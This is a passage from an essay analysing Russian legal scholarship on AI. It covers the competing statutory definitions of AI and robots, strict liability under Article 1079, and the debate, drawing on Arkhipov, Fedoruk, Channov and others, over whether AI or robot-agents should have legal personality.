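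The authors conclude from these features that AI carries a potential risk and is therefore potentially dangerous. They mean this strictly in a formal legal sense, not as a claim about the facts. Their reasoning is presumably that the law has reason to be cautious about something whose behaviour nobody has fixed in advance, even if it has never hurt anyone.

The paper's abstract does not connect this danger with Article 1079, so any conclusion about strict liability is an inference. Potential danger in this sense is probably not enough for strict liability, because Article 1079 covers activities that are especially dangerous to others. Every system with the three features is potentially dangerous in this sense, including a program that sorts photographs. The danger test in the 2016 draft was weak, but it at least depended on whether a robot was more likely to cause harm.

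A reasonable objection is that Article 1079 also works by category, so it covers even a slow car in perfect condition. Parliament could add AI to the list in the same way, and formal danger would then be enough. But experience of road accidents justifies the category of vehicles, and "AI" covers far more varied things.

Naumov, Chekhovskaya and colleagues also distinguish the two ideas. They would allow strict liability only where an AI system qualifies as a source of increased danger and strict liability suits the nature of the relationship. Formal danger seems better suited to justifying precautions before an accident, such as testing or registration, than to deciding who pays after one.

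### Software and robots under each definition

The 2016 draft left out programs that are not part of a physical device. The 2022 definition would cover many of them, because an information system does not need a body that moves. The official definition also covers many. Naumov, Chekhovskaya and colleagues infer from its wording that an AI system may have no physical form. Naumov and Gulfia Kamalova had already described hardware as optional in a 2020 article that Minbaleev quotes.

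The table applies the three definitions to four hypothetical systems. The answers are interpretations of the wording, because no court has applied the draft or the 2022 definition.

| System | A robot under the 2016 draft? | AI under the official definition? | AI under the 2022 definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot that learns its own way of avoiding people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delivery robot whose developers wrote every rule it follows | Yes, if it acts without full human control | Possibly | No |
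| Purchasing program on a server that uses a neural network | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chess program whose developers wrote every rule it follows | No | Possibly | No |

Replacing the draft's definition of a robot with the 2022 definition of AI would therefore include the purchasing program but exclude the second delivery robot, which is just as capable of breaking a pedestrian's leg. A liability law would need to cover both the program and the robot, perhaps by keeping a separate rule for dangerous machines.

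A definition also does not make anyone liable. If the purchasing program causes a stranger to lose money, calling it AI does not determine whether the developer or the courier company should pay. Article 1079 would be difficult to apply even if the program counted as dangerous, because the article makes the possessor liable. It is unclear who possesses a program that a developer runs on its own servers and thousands of customers use.

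In *On the Discussion Regarding the Legal Conceptual Framework*, which Arkhipov did not co-write, Naumov and Kamalova (2025) define AI as a type of information system with certain characteristics. Naumov thus keeps the earlier idea of an information system, but now treats autonomy, self-learning, and the collection and assessment of digital data as secondary, though still significant for regulation. This change would make it easier to include less autonomous software in the definition, but harder to argue that everything the definition covers is potentially dangerous because it is autonomous.

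## Whether AI should be a person in law

In 2017 Arkhipov and Naumov treated legal personality as something lawmakers could grant to a machine if doing so proved useful. In his later texts, Arkhipov starts from the view that the human being is at the centre of law, which leaves much less room for recognising a machine as a legal person.

### The robot-agent as a legal fiction

Under the fiction theory, a company is a person only because the law treats it as one. Arkhipov and Naumov cite a definition of companies as a phenomenon that the legal order creates. A company therefore needs rules on what it owns, who acts for it and who can sue it, but it does not need to resemble a human being. A legislature could write similar rules for a robot-agent, the draft's registered robot with its own property.

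The comparison with a company is imperfect, because people run a company by voting, signing and giving instructions, while under the draft, whoever controls a robot-agent changes the settings of its program, database or information system. The draft would also have let industry bodies write codes of conduct that bind the robot-agents themselves. Those bodies could make robot-agents comply by changing the same settings, whereas a company has to persuade its staff to follow a new rule.

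Arkhipov and Naumov called this legal personality special and limited, and left it to legal theorists to discuss whether granting it made sense. They doubted that the question was pressing yet, but thought the theory was worth developing in advance and said some aspects might already have practical uses. They cited Peter Asaro, who writes on robots and responsibility, for the view that machines are becoming quasi-agents or intermediaries as they take over tasks from people.

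They separated this from the question of when an autonomous system might have a will and be rational in the everyday sense. They said such systems had so far been described mostly in science fiction. A delivery robot could have become a robot-agent without any inner life.

### Feeling bound by a duty

Earlier in 2017, Arkhipov and Naumov published an article on will and legal personality in the law journal Zakon. It seems to set a much stricter requirement for legal personality. According to *Transformation of Legal Personality* (Amelin, Channov and colleagues, 2022), the article treats emotions as a necessary sign of legal personality in anything that can act autonomously. Arkhipov and Naumov define emotions as the ability to experience rights and duties that depend on each other.

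Suppose a customer pays a courier company in advance. The customer feels entitled to the delivery, the manager feels obliged to make it, and each understands that the customer's right is the company's duty. A robot can store the order and drive to the address without feeling any entitlement or obligation.

This use of "emotions" recalls Leon Petrażycki, an earlier St Petersburg legal theorist in the tradition of Arkhipov's department. In the 2025 interview with Zakon, Arkhipov explained that for Petrażycki law arises from a person's psychological experience, so even a contract with an imaginary partner belongs to law. On that theory, a customer who felt bound to a robot might already be in a legal relationship, whatever went on inside the robot.

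Arkhipov is more drawn to a later view, held by his teacher Andrey Polyakov, that law exists only where two subjects recognise each other's dignity. This condition is much harder for a robot to meet, because the robot would itself have to recognise the other subject's dignity.

Amelin and colleagues also cite the Zakon article among works arguing that a robot should answer for its own actions, because blaming a human would often be unfair. This seems to conflict with a requirement of emotions, but the two positions are compatible if only full legal personality requires emotions and lawmakers can grant a limited kind for convenience. The 2016 draft did not go that far, since it made the possessor pay for dangerous harm.

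### The human subject in the 2023 paper

Kropachev and Arkhipov (2023) wrote *Traditional Spiritual and Moral Values in the Context of Digital Transformation of Society* after a presidential decree of November 2022 listed the values that the Russian state wants to preserve, including life, dignity, humanism and justice. They take the list as given and ask what legal effect it can have. The decree approved a planning document, which does not directly give people rights and duties. But Kropachev and Arkhipov argue that lawyers may appeal to its values in hard cases, for example when it is unclear whether a legal term covers a new kind of thing.

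They put a subject with free will, dignity and responsibility at the centre of law, and add that the free will may be a fiction or an irrebuttable presumption. Because traditional values centre on a human being who can make moral judgments, they find it impossible to imagine AI systems as legal persons "in this value sense", as it is now understood. They also find it impossible to imagine legally significant decisions that leave humans out altogether, which was also the position of the 2021 paper on automated decisions.

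The claim concerns what a legal system values, so a country with other values might reach a different result. Kropachev and Arkhipov say the Council of Europe's study of AI is based on an alternative model of values. The words "as it is now understood" also allow for change within Russia.

In their 2023 paper, Kropachev and Arkhipov do not mention the robot-agent, although one of them had drafted a statute giving robots legal capacity. The two texts can be reconciled by distinguishing a moral subject from a technical capacity to own property and make contracts. A robot-agent, much like a company, would have this capacity without being a moral subject. Kropachev and Arkhipov do not draw this distinction.

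### The interview of December 2025

In late 2025 Arkhipov told Zakon that legal questions about AI were largely a matter of fashion. He said AI would not fundamentally change the nature of law, because it was only a way of processing information, and that the legal problems it raised were mostly technical. He also did not believe that it could replace the courts.

Arkhipov compared the excitement about AI with earlier claims that NFTs, digital tokens that people trade as proof of ownership, had "abolished" copyright. He predicted, half-jokingly, that people would forget about AI as soon as the marketing budget ran out, but by late 2026 hundreds of millions of people were using AI chatbots every week. He also suggested, more seriously, that within a couple of years AI might become one information technology among others. Heavy use does not refute that, since people also use databases constantly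 without arguing about them.

Arkhipov's remark that autopilot disputes raise the question of who is a legal subject is more consistent with this than it seems. He also said that applying law to a new technology usually means dispelling a myth about it and remembering that people are using it to communicate with each other. A court that took this approach to a self-driving car would consider the passenger, the owner and the manufacturer rather than the autopilot. Arkhipov did not say this explicitly, but nothing in the interview suggests that he regards the autopilot itself as a possible legal subject.

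Arkhipov also said that even the idea of "I" comes from interaction through language in society, and that this is the essence of subjecthood in law. If so, a program that converses with people all day is a harder case than a robotic arm. Polyakov's principle offers a possible answer, because a chatbot's statement that it respects someone's rights does not show that it recognises anyone.

Arkhipov does not withdraw the concept of the robot-agent in either the 2023 paper or the interview, but his emphasis has changed a great deal, from what lawmakers can construct to whom the law is for.

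### If free will can be a fiction, why not for a machine?

Kropachev and Arkhipov's concession about free will weakens the case against legal personality for robots. A court that holds a careless driver liable assumes that people have free will without first settling whether they do. The law also attributes decisions to companies, which have no minds. If the law can assume a will for people and invent one for companies, a robot's lack of free will cannot be enough to deny it legal personality.

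One answer is that the law's assumption that people have free will is an irrebuttable presumption rather than a fiction. A fiction treats as true something everyone knows to be false, while an irrebuttable presumption treats as true something that may well be true and that no one is allowed to disprove. Experience gives some support to the presumption of free will, because people can understand a rule, decide whether to follow it and resent being wronged. A robot would need a fiction, so a company is a closer comparison than a human being.

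In *Robot (Artificial Intelligence System) as a Subject (Quasi-Subject) of Law*, Channov (2022) argues that that comparison fails too. Following a dissertation by E. V. Ponomareva, he describes a company's will as an abstraction from the wills of particular people. If a courier company decides to buy ten robots, somebody in the company made that decision. A robot's choice of route does not come from human decisions in this way.

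Channov therefore disagrees with Gadzhiev and Voynikanis (2018), who looked for legal forms suited to the digital economy in *Can a Robot Be a Subject of Law?* Channov reports that they propose to treat robots as new kinds of legal entity, the category that includes companies. The proposal has some weight because Gadzhiev was then a judge of Russia's Constitutional Court. It also resembles the thinking behind the robot-agent.

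The difference Channov identifies is real but smaller than it first appears. A company that sells through a website may make thousands of contracts that no employee considers. Those contracts reflect human will only in that people set up the system and can change it. The same would be true of a robot-agent's contracts, since its owner has to put it into service and its controller can alter its settings.

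A better reply is that the fiction of legal personality exists to serve people. Treating a company as a person lets people pool their property and act together, and its gains and losses ultimately fall on people. A robot's legal personality would also have to serve people, and they can often get the same benefit without it. For example, a courier company that wants to risk only 300,000 roubles on automated deliveries could set up a subsidiary with that sum to run the robot. The subsidiary would have a human director whom a customer or a court could deal with.

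This reply means that lawmakers need a practical reason to make a machine a legal person, though it does not prove that a machine cannot be one. Arkhipov and Naumov did not claim to have an urgent reason in 2017.

The argument from emotions has a similar limit. Amelin and colleagues suggest that legal responsibility could prevent harm by robots through four procedures:

- building legal requirements into a robot's behaviour
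- updating the robot when the law changes
- recording incidents
- destroying a series of robots whose actions have unacceptable consequences

None of these measures requires a robot to feel anything, so a machine without emotions could still be subject to rules in a useful sense. But in practice people would have to carry out or arrange each measure, and they could do so just as well if the robot were ordinary property.

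### Fedoruk's dissertation

Elena Fedoruk's 2024 dissertation, which Arkhipov supervised, rejects legal personality for AI much more firmly than anything published under Arkhipov's own name. Fedoruk examined a sample of proposals for giving AI a special legal status and found that all of them relied on its autonomy. In her view, they confuse technical autonomy, which is a device's ability to work without outside intervention, with legal autonomy, which belongs to a subject who is responsible because they have free will, even if that free will is only an irrebuttable presumption. A robot vacuum cleaner has technical autonomy as soon as it starts cleaning, but making it work for longer or in more rooms would not give it legal autonomy.

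Fedoruk concludes that AI can only be an instrument, means or method of wrongdoing. A robot sent to injure a neighbour is an instrument, while an AI built to launch destructive programs on the Internet is a method. Fedoruk also treats a self-learning system as an instrument when it has "made a decision" to do something unlawful that no human chose.

Several rules follow from this:

- In each case, a court must identify a developer, manufacturer, seller or user who is responsible, or a group of them.
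- Nobody is exempt because the responsible person is supposedly impossible to find, and nobody may shift responsibility onto the AI.
- A high degree of technical autonomy does not excuse the people behind the system. It may reduce their punishment, provided that the code contained no harmful functions planted on purpose and no accidental errors that could lead to harm.
- People who develop or operate AI in an experimental legal regime must still compensate for harm, even if everyone knew that the AI might make mistakes.

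These rules are useful mainly because they stop companies from using the complexity of their software to avoid responsibility. Fedoruk leaves it to the separate branches of law to decide whether the courier company or the developer should pay for a pedestrian's broken leg. The word "always" needs some care, because under existing law force majeure can still leave a victim with nobody to claim from. Fedoruk's rule makes more sense as a ban on using AI as an excuse than as a promise that someone will pay for every accident.

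Her criticism of earlier proposals is too broad. She says that they left aside the question of who would be responsible for what the new subjects did. But the robotics draft that her supervisor co-wrote contains an article on that question. The article has gaps, but Arkhipov and Naumov did not ignore the question.

Her main argument also depends on keeping the present concept of law, since she accepts that AI cannot be responsible "without changing the fundamental concepts of law". To answer someone who wants to change those concepts, she needs a further argument, and hers is that liability exists to protect human values, which a new kind of machine does not alter. That is a good reason to make people answer for harm, but less obviously a reason to forbid a robot from holding a small fund for its contracts.

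### Other Russian positions

Russian lawyers have not settled whether AI should be a person in law. Anisimov (2026), in *Legal Personality of Robots*, sets out the arguments on both sides of an active debate in Russia and abroad. Uvarkin (2026), a Moscow lawyer, states his conclusion in the title of *The Autonomy of a Person and the Autonomy of Artificial Intelligence Systems, or Why Algorithmic Computing Systems Will Not Be Recognised as a Subject of Law*. He uses one Russian word for a person's autonomy and another for a machine's, which puts him close to Fedoruk.

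Channov's position is between these refusals and the view of Gadzhiev and Voynikanis. He points out that a legislature can make anything a legal subject but cannot give it a will. Whether robots have a will depends on what the word means. If it requires self-awareness, existing systems do not have one. If it means the ability to set a goal and reach it, many of them already have one, and full legal personality is at least possible. Having a will is not sufficient for legal personality, however, because slaves plainly had wills and Roman law still treated them as objects.

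Even so, Channov considers full legal personality premature because he sees no advantage in it over a more modest status. He would make some robots quasi-subjects, which the law treats as participants in certain relationships for convenience, though they do not have all the features of a real subject. The usual examples are nations, families and groups of workers, to which lawyers attribute rights. He argues that for robots, duties and responsibility matter more than rights.

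He also thinks the fear that machines with legal personality would escape human control is exaggerated, because a system will not stop obeying commands when someone tells it that it is now a legal subject. This is a fair point about the software, but it does not address property. If a statute gave a robot its own money, the owner's legal power over that money could shrink even if the robot still obeyed every command.

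Arkhipov and Naumov's "special limited" personality sounds like the status of a quasi-subject. However, Channov, Amelin and their colleagues distinguish a real subject from a quasi-subject by its separate property, which a robot-agent would have had from the start. They add that a real subject should be able to take part in many kinds of relationship. The robot-agent falls short of this because the government would have decided which activities were open to it.

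They also describe how a robot's limited legal status could expand. Lawmakers might begin by requiring a fund to compensate the victims of a particular robot. It would then seem sensible to let the robot own the fund, then use the money for other purposes, and then earn more. Each step would bring the robot into further legal relationships. The 2016 draft would have skipped the early steps and let robots trade from the start.
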